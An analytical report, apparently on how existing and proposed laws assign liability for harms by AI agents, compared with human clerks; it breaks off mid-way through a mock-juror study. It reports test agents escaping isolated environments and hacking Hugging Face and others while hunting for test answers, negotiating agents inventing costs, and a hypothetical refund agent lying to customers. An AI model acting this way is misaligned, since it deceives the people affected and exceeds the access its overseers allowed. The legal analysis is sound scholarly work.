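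Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. Some courts award a patient the full loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's carelessness caused it. If better testing by a shop would have had a 40% chance of preventing a customer's $100,000 burn, the customer would receive $40,000. Under the ordinary rule she would receive nothing, because she could not show that the shop's carelessness more likely than not caused the burn. Courts have mostly limited proportional awards to medical cases.

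She could instead sue the developer under product liability law. An American court would first have to accept that the AI agent is a product. Herbosch expects most courts to accept this, but the developer could argue that it supplies a service, especially if it runs the agent on its own computers and charges for the answers. She would then have to prove a defect. A wrong answer is not enough, because every AI agent makes some mistakes. Under the usual test for a design defect, she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

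A developer can also reduce its liability by warning the shop not to rely on the agent for safety advice. Herbosch expects courts to demand more care from deployers who know the risks, so the warning would strengthen the customer's case against the shop even if she never saw it.

### Financial loss without injury

Many AI agents do office work, where a mistake is more likely to cost someone money than to injure anyone. American courts recognise no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. The main exceptions are contracts and careless advice to someone entitled to rely on it. If a shop's refund desk wrongly tells a café owner that her freezer's warranty has expired and she pays for the repair herself, she can claim under the warranty whether a clerk or an AI agent misled her. If the café has to close for a week, its suppliers lose orders too, but they usually cannot recover anything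 from the shop, whether the mistake was the clerk's or the agent's.

Suing the developer rarely helps, because American product liability law excludes purely financial losses. The café owner has no contract with the developer, so if her contract with the shop does not cover a loss, she may have nobody to claim it from.

A rule that treats people and AI agents identically can still give the AI agent a liability advantage. If clerks' mistakes cause outsiders $10,000 a year in uncompensated losses and the AI agent's mistakes cause $50,000, the difference adds $40,000 to the liability advantage. Anyone estimating the advantage therefore has to compare the amounts of harm as well as the legal rules.

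### Discrimination

Discrimination law often places the duty directly on the employer, so switching to an AI agent matters less. An American job applicant can challenge a practice that excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, such as people over 40, without proving that anyone intended the exclusion or was careless. The employer must then justify the practice, whether a recruiter or a program applied it.

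In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on AI screening, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him when he applied for jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of those employers. The alleged agent was Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, whereas Li describes the AI system itself as the employer's agent. In May 2025 the court allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

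If the theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue a second company as well as the employer. They may also find it easier to prove bias in one program than in many separate managers. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women who had worked at Walmart, partly because local managers had discretion over pay and promotions. Applicants screened by the same program have more in common. But they still need the records, and Li warns that AI agents leave a thin audit trail and can behave differently each time.

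The refund desk is a harder case. If it refuses refunds to customers of one race more often, those customers can win under the main American statute on race discrimination in contracts only if they prove the discrimination was intentional.

### Defamation

Suppose the refund desk falsely tells a delivery company that a customer is a known fraudster. The customer must prove that the statement was about her, that someone else received it and that it could damage her reputation. In the United States, a private individual generally has to prove at least negligence about whether the statement was true. A clerk's failure to check would satisfy that requirement, and the shop would pay. With an AI agent, the customer must again look for carelessness by the company behind it.

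An American case shows how difficult that can be. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled against him in May 2025, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The court also found that the journalist had not believed the statement and that Walters had suffered no damage, so he might have lost even if a person had written it.

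A German ruling against Google reached the opposite result. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued it on 28 May 2026, and it received wide attention in June. Google's search engine shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its links. When users searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", the summaries wrongly linked the publisher to dubious companies and described it as luring customers into subscriptions.

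*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the summaries were Google's own content, so this protection did not apply. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, they reasoned that the summaries used their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. They also reasoned that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites, because those sites had never made the claims. Users' ability to check the links themselves did not help Google's case.

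The court barred Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages and did not need to find Google careless. German law generally requires fault for damages, so the publishers would have to prove more to get compensation for lost sales. The order is provisional, and Google was set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

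### The claims side by side

The table compares what the victim has to prove against the shop, mainly under American law. It assumes the shop bought the AI agent from a separate developer.

| Claim | If a clerk did it | If an AI agent did it | Difference for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The clerk had real or apparent authority, and the shop broke the promise | The same, with the AI agent in the clerk's place | Little or none |
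| Negligent misstatement | The clerk carelessly made a false statement, and the victim reasonably relied on it | The shop itself was careless, which a court may infer from the wrong answer | Small if courts follow *Moffatt*, larger if they do not |
| Injury or property damage | The clerk's carelessness at work caused the harm | The shop's own carelessness caused the harm | Large if the shop was careful |
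| Purely financial loss | A contract covers the loss, or the victim was entitled to rely on the clerk's careless advice | The same contract claim, or the shop's own carelessness in giving the advice | Little under a contract; none for most outsiders, who recover nothing either way |
| Discriminatory effect in hiring | A practice excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group | The same | Little or none |
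| Defamation | The clerk made a false and damaging statement without taking care to check it | The shop itself was careless about the truth of the statement | Possibly large |

### What California's AB 316 does

California has barred one of the arguments that Air Canada tried. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section prohibits defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

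AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new claim, so the victim still has to prove every part of an existing one. The statute does not attribute an AI agent's mistakes to the deployer the way courts attribute an employee's negligence to the employer. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else.

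Under AB 316, the shop in the heater case could not avoid liability by arguing that its AI agent had acted on its own. But it could argue that it had tested and supervised the agent properly, or that nobody could have foreseen the failure. If the judge or jury agreed, the customer would lose her negligence claim. So AB 316 does not change the $120,000 of unpaid harm in the refund desk example.

The Judiciary Committee acknowledged in its analysis that no defendant had yet won with the barred argument. The statute may become more useful as AI agents act with less human direction, because companies will have more opportunities to try that argument. Business groups had worried that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about what an AI system did. Lawmakers amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, but courts will have to distinguish a forbidden claim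 that the AI acted autonomously from a permitted claim that the defendant's carelessness did not cause the harm.

### The European directives

The European Union has done more to help victims, but mainly in claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

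Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless its owner used it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or damage to reputation by themselves. If the refund agent's software were defective, the burned customer could claim from its developer, and so could her neighbour for the damage to his home, but a company that rented the flat next door as an office could not.

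Manufacturers are the first to be liable, including those that make a defective component such as an AI model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or certain other companies in the supply chain. A shop is not liable under these rules for merely using an AI agent. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it builds its own agent, puts its own brand on one so that it appears to be the maker, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. A firm that wants to avoid this liability therefore has a reason to buy a finished agent and use it without rebranding or substantially modifying it.

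The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. In most EU countries they can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

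Bad advice may still fall outside the directive, which treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The refund agent's developer could argue that the agent's reassurance about the heater was also just information. The customer would answer that software which misjudges safety complaints is itself defective. She seems to have the better argument, but the court has not ruled on this question.

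A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have applied to deployers too. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. If a victim showed that a company was at fault, courts would, under certain conditions, have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. This would have helped the customer of a shop that had tested its AI agent too little, but not the customer of a careful shop, because she would still have had to show fault.

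### Whether existing law leaves a gap

Many writers think that ordinary liability law will struggle with AI agents. In its analysis of the California bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, which makes it hard to decide who is to blame. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI systems were cheaper and also relieved it of responsibility for mistakes.

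Herbosch disagrees with the first of these arguments. He thinks much legal writing exaggerates how unusual AI is, and that negligence law can cope with its unpredictability because a defendant only has to foresee the general kind of harm. This is convincing for the refund desk. The shop may not know which sentence its AI agent will get wrong, but it can easily foresee that bad safety advice could lead to a fire.

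Even if the shop foresaw the harm, however, it is not liable if it took reasonable precautions. Herbosch acknowledges that victims then bear the loss. He wants developers to face strict liability in most cases and courts to expect more of well-informed deployers. He suggests, for example, treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

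He also compares AI agents mainly with other products. A firm that carefully uses a well-made machine has never had to pay for every accident it causes, so on that comparison the unpaid harm is not new. But a firm deciding whether to replace its clerks would compare the agent with people whose negligent mistakes it would have paid for. Herbosch even writes that an AI agent's failure to outperform people does not show negligence, since it may bring other benefits such as efficiency. On that view, a shop could cite its lower costs as part of why it was reasonable to use a less safe agent.

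Schneier's worry is therefore justified for injuries and property damage, and probably for defamation in the United States. It is much less so for broken promises and discriminatory hiring, where the firm remains liable whether a person or an AI agent did the work. He also treats the Air Canada decision as a possible precedent for a broad duty of care for chatbots, but a small-claims case about a discount is weak support for that.

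Some researchers at Harvard instead see the gap in dangerous AI systems that nobody controls, where they expect existing law to have trouble finding anyone responsible. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their comparison to animals in medieval English law, in which these systems are like wolves and systems with an accountable owner are like dogs. The refund agent clearly has an owner, but knowing whom to sue does not help the burned customer if she cannot show that the shop was careless.

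In Europe, the developer may cover part of this gap. Suppose the new directive made the developer pay for half of the refund agent's $120,000 of unpaid harm, and the developer raised its fee by $60,000 a year to match. The AI agent would then cost the shop $530,000, still less than the $540,000 cost of using people, although society would be $30,000 a year better off with the clerks. The shop would keep the clerks only if the developer had to pay for more than $70,000 of the harm and passed that cost on.

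## Checking wrongs that require intent

Most of the claims against the appliance shop depend on whether it was careful, or require no fault at all. But fraud, hacking, price-fixing and most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false. A company has no mind, so courts normally rely on what its employees knew and intended. If an AI agent does the work and no employee knew what it was doing, a court may have no employee's knowledge or intent to rely on.

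A liability shield is most plausible for wrongs that require intent, because even perfect evidence may not help the victim. A complete record of the AI agent's work could prove both that a false message cost a customer money and that no person knew about the message.

Suppose the shop tells its refund desk to keep costs down, and a clerk starts telling customers that the refund period has expired when he knows it hasn't. That is fraud, and because he lied partly for the shop's benefit, an American court can hold the shop liable too, even if his manager had forbidden him to lie. Now suppose an AI agent receives the same instruction and starts sending customers the same false message because doing so ends most requests. Customers lose just as much, but nobody at the shop knows the message is false.

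If 5,000 customers of a shop each lose a $40 refund, the shop keeps $200,000. It owes them the money under their contracts whether a clerk or an AI agent misled them, but few people go to court over $40. If one customer in twenty insists on payment, the shop repays $10,000 and keeps $190,000. Punitive damages and criminal fines can make such a scheme unprofitable, but they usually require proof of more than carelessness.

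### How a company comes to know something

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced many American states, ranks four states of mind. A person acts with purpose if they aim at a result, and with knowledge if they are aware of what they are doing or causing. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence, the lowest of the four, is enough for most accident claims but few serious crimes.

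Courts attribute these states of mind to companies through their employees. *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article by Gervais and Nay on AI and legal intent, explains that American courts have convicted companies on this basis for over a century. Some courts also combine what several employees knew, so a company can be treated as knowing something that no single employee fully understood. But this approach cannot establish the company's knowledge if no employee knew any of the relevant facts.

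Replacing the clerk with an AI agent also removes the threat of prison, which might have deterred him even if the shop stood to gain from the fraud.

### Diamantis's argument

Diamantis (2020) argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that companies will become increasingly immune to liability as algorithms take over their employees' decisions. He explains in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs that many statutes require a company to have had a particular state of mind, such as a purpose to discriminate, knowledge of inside information or an agreement to fix prices. American courts look for an employee who had that state of mind and attribute it to the company under respondeat superior, the same doctrine that makes employers vicariously liable. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state to attribute, so the doctrine cannot supply the required state of mind, even if the company behaves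 exactly as it would with guilty employees.

Diamantis accepts that a company is liable in the ordinary way if an employee designed its algorithm to break the law, but he expects that most cases will involve no such employee. The designers may have been careless or reckless, which is not enough under a statute that requires knowledge or purpose. Algorithms that learn for themselves can also solve problems in ways nobody anticipated, and so cause harm even though everyone involved is innocent.

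One of his examples is a financial institution whose trading algorithm uses inside information. Suppose a bank's computers hold a client's unpublished merger plans. If a trader read the plans and bought the client's shares, the bank would be liable for insider trading. If a trading program found the plans and bought the shares, and no employee had read them or knew what the program was using, the bank would make the same profit, but no employee would be guilty.

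Diamantis thinks companies have a reason to automate too early, because they are less likely to be liable for an algorithm's misconduct than for an employee's. Safe algorithms take years of testing and should start with small pilots.

Diamantis's remedy borrows the "extended mind" thesis from philosophy, which holds that a person's mind can include outside aids such as a calculator or a card index of contacts. He would similarly extend a company's mind to the algorithms that do its thinking. If a company used an algorithm in an employee's role, courts would treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if its employees had behaved the same way. The bank would then count as knowing about the merger, because it would have known if its traders had made those trades with those files open.

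The legal part of this argument is convincing for statutes that require knowledge or purpose. The prediction about early automation is less certain, because wages probably matter more than the risk of prosecution for most office work. The remedy also needs a limit. A large company stores far more information than its staff could read, and treating it as knowing all of it would make it guilty where a similar company run by people would be innocent. Comparing the company's behaviour with that of employees would limit this to some extent, but courts would still have to decide what kind of employee to use for the comparison.

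### Whether courts can infer intent anyway

Gervais and Nay think existing law can do most of what Diamantis wants. They argue that legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility, and that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts. In 1954, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Criminal courts infer intent from what defendants do, and they treat deliberately avoiding the truth ("wilful blindness") as knowledge.

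On this view, a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the company behind it responsible, without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In one, AI agents met a series of obstacles while carrying out a task and kept to the original goal in all fifty trials. In the other, AI agents negotiated with each other and invented budget limits and costs. These results come from controlled tests and may not hold for other systems, but they make the false refund messages easier to foresee, since a shop that tells an agent to save money should expect that it might mislead customers to do so.

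Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional: autonomy and initiative, goal persistence, inducement of reliance, opacity, and deployment context. Their main case study is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had used a companion chatbot.

The chatbot composed its own replies, which suggests autonomy, and it kept track of the conversation and adapted to what he wrote, which suggests persistence. Its apparent empathy encouraged him to rely on it. If the company could not explain the chatbot's replies, their opacity would count against the company, because he and his family would have been even less able to explain them. The deployment context counts heavily because the company had made the chatbot available to minors. Most of the factors therefore favour treating the chatbot's behaviour as intentional,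 although Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each should have.

In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed *Garcia* to go ahead. The family's claims included negligence and product liability, which do not require proof that anyone intended the harm. The case therefore shows that tort law can deal with a chatbot's behaviour, but it does not settle what would happen under a statute that requires intent.

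Gervais and Nay accept that an AI system might meet their test in tort law but not in criminal law, which they consider the hardest area. They reject attributing a guilty mind to the system itself, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. Instead, they rely mainly on the recklessness of the people who deploy it, on wilful blindness, and on possible new offences for creating unjustifiable risks. Recklessness would not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge, so Diamantis's gap remains wherever employees neither knew about the wrong nor deliberately avoided finding out. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the problem by using objective standards of behaviour that do not depend on intent.

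At the refund desk, the gap would narrow once customers complained about the false expiry dates. A manager who read the complaints would know the dates were false, and one who suspected it and told staff to delete the complaints unread would be wilfully blind. A manager who never thought to check would neither know nor be wilfully blind. The shop might therefore be safer from a fraud charge if it rarely checked its AI agent, although this could make it negligent.

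### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Semafor reported that the agents were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack.

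Besides Hugging Face, the OpenAI models targeted a customer of another AI company and gained access to at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion article on the congressman's website. In August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also breached other organisations during tests. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) says that by the end of September, Senator Josh Hawley's list of recent targets included US government departments, the Australian government, companies and universities.

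Stan observes that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that nobody could yet say who was liable when an AI agent did it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

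The central offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or to have exceeded the access they had. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance that requires prosecutors to show that defendants knew at the time what made their access unauthorised. A human intruder would normally have known this. But nobody at the AI companies had asked the agents to break into anything, so prosecutors would struggle to find a person with that knowledge. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act to bring charges over these hacks.

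Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that a company that lets it happen again acts knowingly. This seems a better argument for recklessness than for intent. A company that has read about earlier intrusions knows that its agents might enter someone else's computer, but it may still not know when they do. The argument would be much stronger against a company that saw an intrusion in its own logs and let it continue.

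The intent requirement also affects compensation. The Act allows some victims to sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but they too must show that the access was intentional. Hugging Face could instead claim that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care to isolate its test. But much of the cost of an intrusion is purely financial, and American negligence law seldom covers such losses.

State law may offer another route. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, not damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but says the lawsuit has no merit.

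OpenAI was testing its own models when they broke into Hugging Face, so it was both developer and deployer. The incident is not evidence that OpenAI used AI agents to escape the hacking law. But a security company that replaced its human testers with AI agents would benefit from the same gap in that law, whatever its reason.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, one of several federal proposals on AI liability. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking.

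According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and had not put reasonable safeguards in place against it. Both would face civil liability and criminal penalties, and the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against them. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

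For developers, this would replace the intent requirement with something close to negligence. After the 2026 incidents, a company that builds advanced AI agents could hardly claim it had no reason to know its agents could hack. Cases against developers would therefore depend mostly on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

The standard for operators, who would include deployers such as the shop, is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless deployment". A shop that ignored a serious warning about its AI agent could be liable if recklessness is enough, but could escape liability if the standard requires it to have known that the agent would cause damage.

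The bill would narrow the gap for hacking but not close it. If a clerk broke into a supplier's computer partly to help the shop, a court could attribute his intent to the shop, even if it had supervised him carefully. If an AI agent did the same, neither a careful developer nor an unaware shop would be liable under the bill. The bill also would not change the law on fraud or price-fixing.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced the bill, but it faces opposition. According to Roll Call, Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, which want to avoid regulation that might slow American companies in competition with China. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for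 Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts who doubted that this law was strong enough. The disagreement continued into December, when House Democrats signalled that they wanted new rules and Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the old ones (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that AI agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared them to tools, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson also criticised companies for describing AI agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair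 Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his view that businesses remain responsible when their AI agents go wrong.

This position is sound for consumer protection, because the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices does not require intent to deceive. The FTC could act against the shop over the false refund messages whether a clerk or an AI agent had sent them. The tool comparison fits the intrusions less well, because nobody had told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the hacking laws do not extend to AI agents as easily as consumer protection law does.

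Ferguson has been more reluctant to hold developers responsible for what their customers do. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. That suggests the FTC would pursue the shop before the developer of its refund agent. But the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over recent incidents, including cases where AI agents left their test environments.

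### Finding the gap in a particular task

To find the intent gap, a reviewer can list every offence or other intentional wrong that a person could commit while doing the task, and the state of mind each requires. The reviewer then asks whose knowledge or intention would satisfy that requirement once an AI agent has replaced the employee. The table does this under American law for a shop that also lets its agent set prices and order from suppliers.

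| Wrong | Required state of mind | With a clerk | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud about refund rights | Knowing that a statement is false, or not caring whether it is true | The clerk who lied | A manager who knew of the false messages or deliberately avoided finding out |
| Hacking a supplier | Intentional access without authorisation | The clerk who broke in | Someone who told the AI agent to break in, or perhaps saw it happening and let it continue |
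| Fixing prices with a rival | An agreement with the rival | The employee who made the agreement | Someone who agreed to let AI agents coordinate prices; possibly nobody if the agents learned to match prices by themselves |
| Refusing refunds because of race | An intention to discriminate | The clerk who refused them | Someone who set or kept the AI agent's rules in order to discriminate |
| Deceptive business practice under the FTC's general ban | None | Nobody's is needed | Nobody's is needed |

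Each answer in the last column should name an actual person who has a realistic chance of knowing. If the shop says that a supervisor would notice false refund messages, the reviewer should check whether the supervisor reads them and has the refund rules at hand. Ferguson said that audit trails show what really happened, and an AI agent's logs can also show when an employee first saw a problem. If nobody is assigned to read the logs, the reviewer should treat the gap as open.

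An open gap matters only to the extent that no other claim covers the same harm. In the refund example, the shop keeps $190,000 after repaying the customers who insist. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone would prove a clerk's fraud and make the shop give up that money, but only a 25% chance that a regulator or a class action would make the shop give it up if an AI agent had sent the messages. The expected unpaid harm is then $76,000 with the clerk and $142,500 with the AI agent, a difference of $66,500. If the chance of such a scheme is 10% a year with either one, the intent gap adds $6,650 a year to the AI agent's liability advantage.

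That is small compared with the $100,000 advantage the shop already had. The intent gap would probably matter more at a bank's trading desk, where one trade on inside information can earn millions and liability depends heavily on what the trader knew.

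## Tracing how costs are passed to users, victims and human overseers

A firm can lose in court and still avoid paying much of the damages. Suppose the heater fire does $100,000 of damage to the neighbour's flat, and the shop was plainly careless because it had given its AI agent last year's recall list. The neighbour has a good negligence claim. The shop's final share of the $100,000 depends on its contract with the developer, how a jury divides the fault, and whether the others at fault can pay.

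A jury may find the customer partly to blame because she used the agent, believed its answer and left the heater on. The shop also employs a supervisor to watch the agent's replies, and the supervisor missed this one.

| Where the loss can move | What moves it | Who ends up with it |
|---|---|---|
| From the shop to the developer | The shop's rights under the contract | The developer, up to any cap |
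| From the developer to the shop | A disclaimer, cap or indemnity | The shop |
| From the shop to the customer | A jury's finding that she was partly at fault | The customer, or the neighbour if she cannot pay |
| From the shop to the neighbour | A jury's finding that he was partly at fault | The neighbour |
| From the shop to the supervisor | Blame inside the firm and in public | The supervisor, who may lose her job although the shop pays the damages |

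A loss adds to the unpaid harm if it ends up with the neighbour, but not if it only moves between the shop and the developer, because one of those two companies still pays it.

### Moving the loss by contract

Suppose the developer's contract with the shop contains three terms. In a disclaimer, the developer warns that the agent can give wrong answers and makes the shop responsible for checking them. A liability cap limits what the developer can owe the shop to one year's fees, or $60,000. An indemnity requires the shop to repay the developer if an outsider sues the developer over the shop's use of the agent.

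If the neighbour wins $100,000 from the shop, the shop can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, and perhaps nothing if the disclaimer holds. If the loss is $12 million, the shop bears at least $11.94 million because of the cap. If the neighbour sues the developer instead and wins, the developer pays him and bills the shop for the amount.

None of these terms reduces the neighbour's claim, because he never agreed to them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, also point out that the law often forbids companies to limit their product liability by contract, as the new EU directive does. The neighbour loses only if the company that owes him money cannot pay, a particular risk with firms that have little capital.

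Contracts can also move losses towards the developer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software produced. But a small shop can rarely negotiate such a promise. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, argues that firms further down the supply chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little bargaining power. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict some of the terms developers can impose.

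These terms may be unfair to the shop, but they barely distort its choice between a clerk and an AI agent. If the law made the developer liable for the refund agent's rare $12 million loss, the developer could raise its fee to cover the expected cost or make the shop indemnify it, and the shop would take that cost into account either way. This assumes that the shop understands the contract and could pay what it has promised. A shop that expects to go bankrupt before paying will treat the indemnity as nearly free.

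The terms matter more for safety, because the company that bears the loss has the strongest reason to prevent it. A shop can check replies and update the recall list, but it cannot retrain the model.

### Colorado's rule

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* bans some of these indemnities. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their "relative fault".

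Suppose a screening program unlawfully rejects an older applicant, who wins $100,000. The court assigns 70% of the fault to the employer, which ignored complaints about the program, and 30% to the developer, which tested it badly. The employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. A contract term requiring the employer to cover the developer's $30,000 would be void, because it would relieve the developer of liability for its own conduct. Either company may still insure itself.

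The developer is liable only if the employer used the program in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the employer used it in another way and the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires, the ban on indemnities does not apply to the developer.

The act would not help the neighbour, because its rule on dividing fault applies only to discrimination claims and the act excludes "customer service triage" from the decisions it covers. It also leaves other commercial terms enforceable, so courts will have to decide when a liability cap has the same effect as a banned indemnity. The act does not make each company liable for the other's share, so if the developer went bankrupt, the applicant could lose $30,000 unless another Colorado law let her collect it from the employer.

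### How percentages of fault become money

American juries often express fault in percentages, which the judge then converts into money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the main rules using the example of an injury worth $100,000.

The judge must first decide how any fault by the victim affects the award. Comparative negligence reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who was 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still use, the same victim recovers nothing. Many states compromise by denying recovery only if the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

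If there are several defendants, the judge also needs a rule for dividing the damages among them. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and the victim was 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects $1,000 from the rich defendant and whatever the poor one can pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant. Some states apply this rule only to a defendant whose share of fault passes a threshold, such as 51%.

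The difference can determine whether the neighbour receives anything. In the table, the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the shop, 70% to the customer, who has no money, and 10% to the neighbour, who had taken the battery out of his smoke alarm.

| Rules | The neighbour receives | The neighbour bears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $20,000 | $80,000 |
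| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |

Replacing a clerk with an AI agent can change the percentages of fault. If a clerk is at fault, the court adds the clerk's share to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court combined them into 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

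A jury cannot assign a share of the fault to an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person. Suppose a jury would have put 30% of the fault for the fire on a clerk, 20% on the shop's own carelessness, 40% on the customer and 10% on the neighbour. The shop would be liable for 50%, its own share plus the clerk's. If an AI agent wrote the reply instead, the jury has to reassign the clerk's 30%. If it does so in proportion to the other shares, the shop's share is about 29%. Under proportionate liability, the shop then pays about $21,000 less than if a clerk had written the reply.

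### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested where people put such blame. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and taught them a simplified version of legal fault. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, and the victim in each case lost $100,000:

- A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer crying that she has been kidnapped, only one of which he made with AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to cheat her husband.
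- A man with kidney disease follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the plan's warning to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
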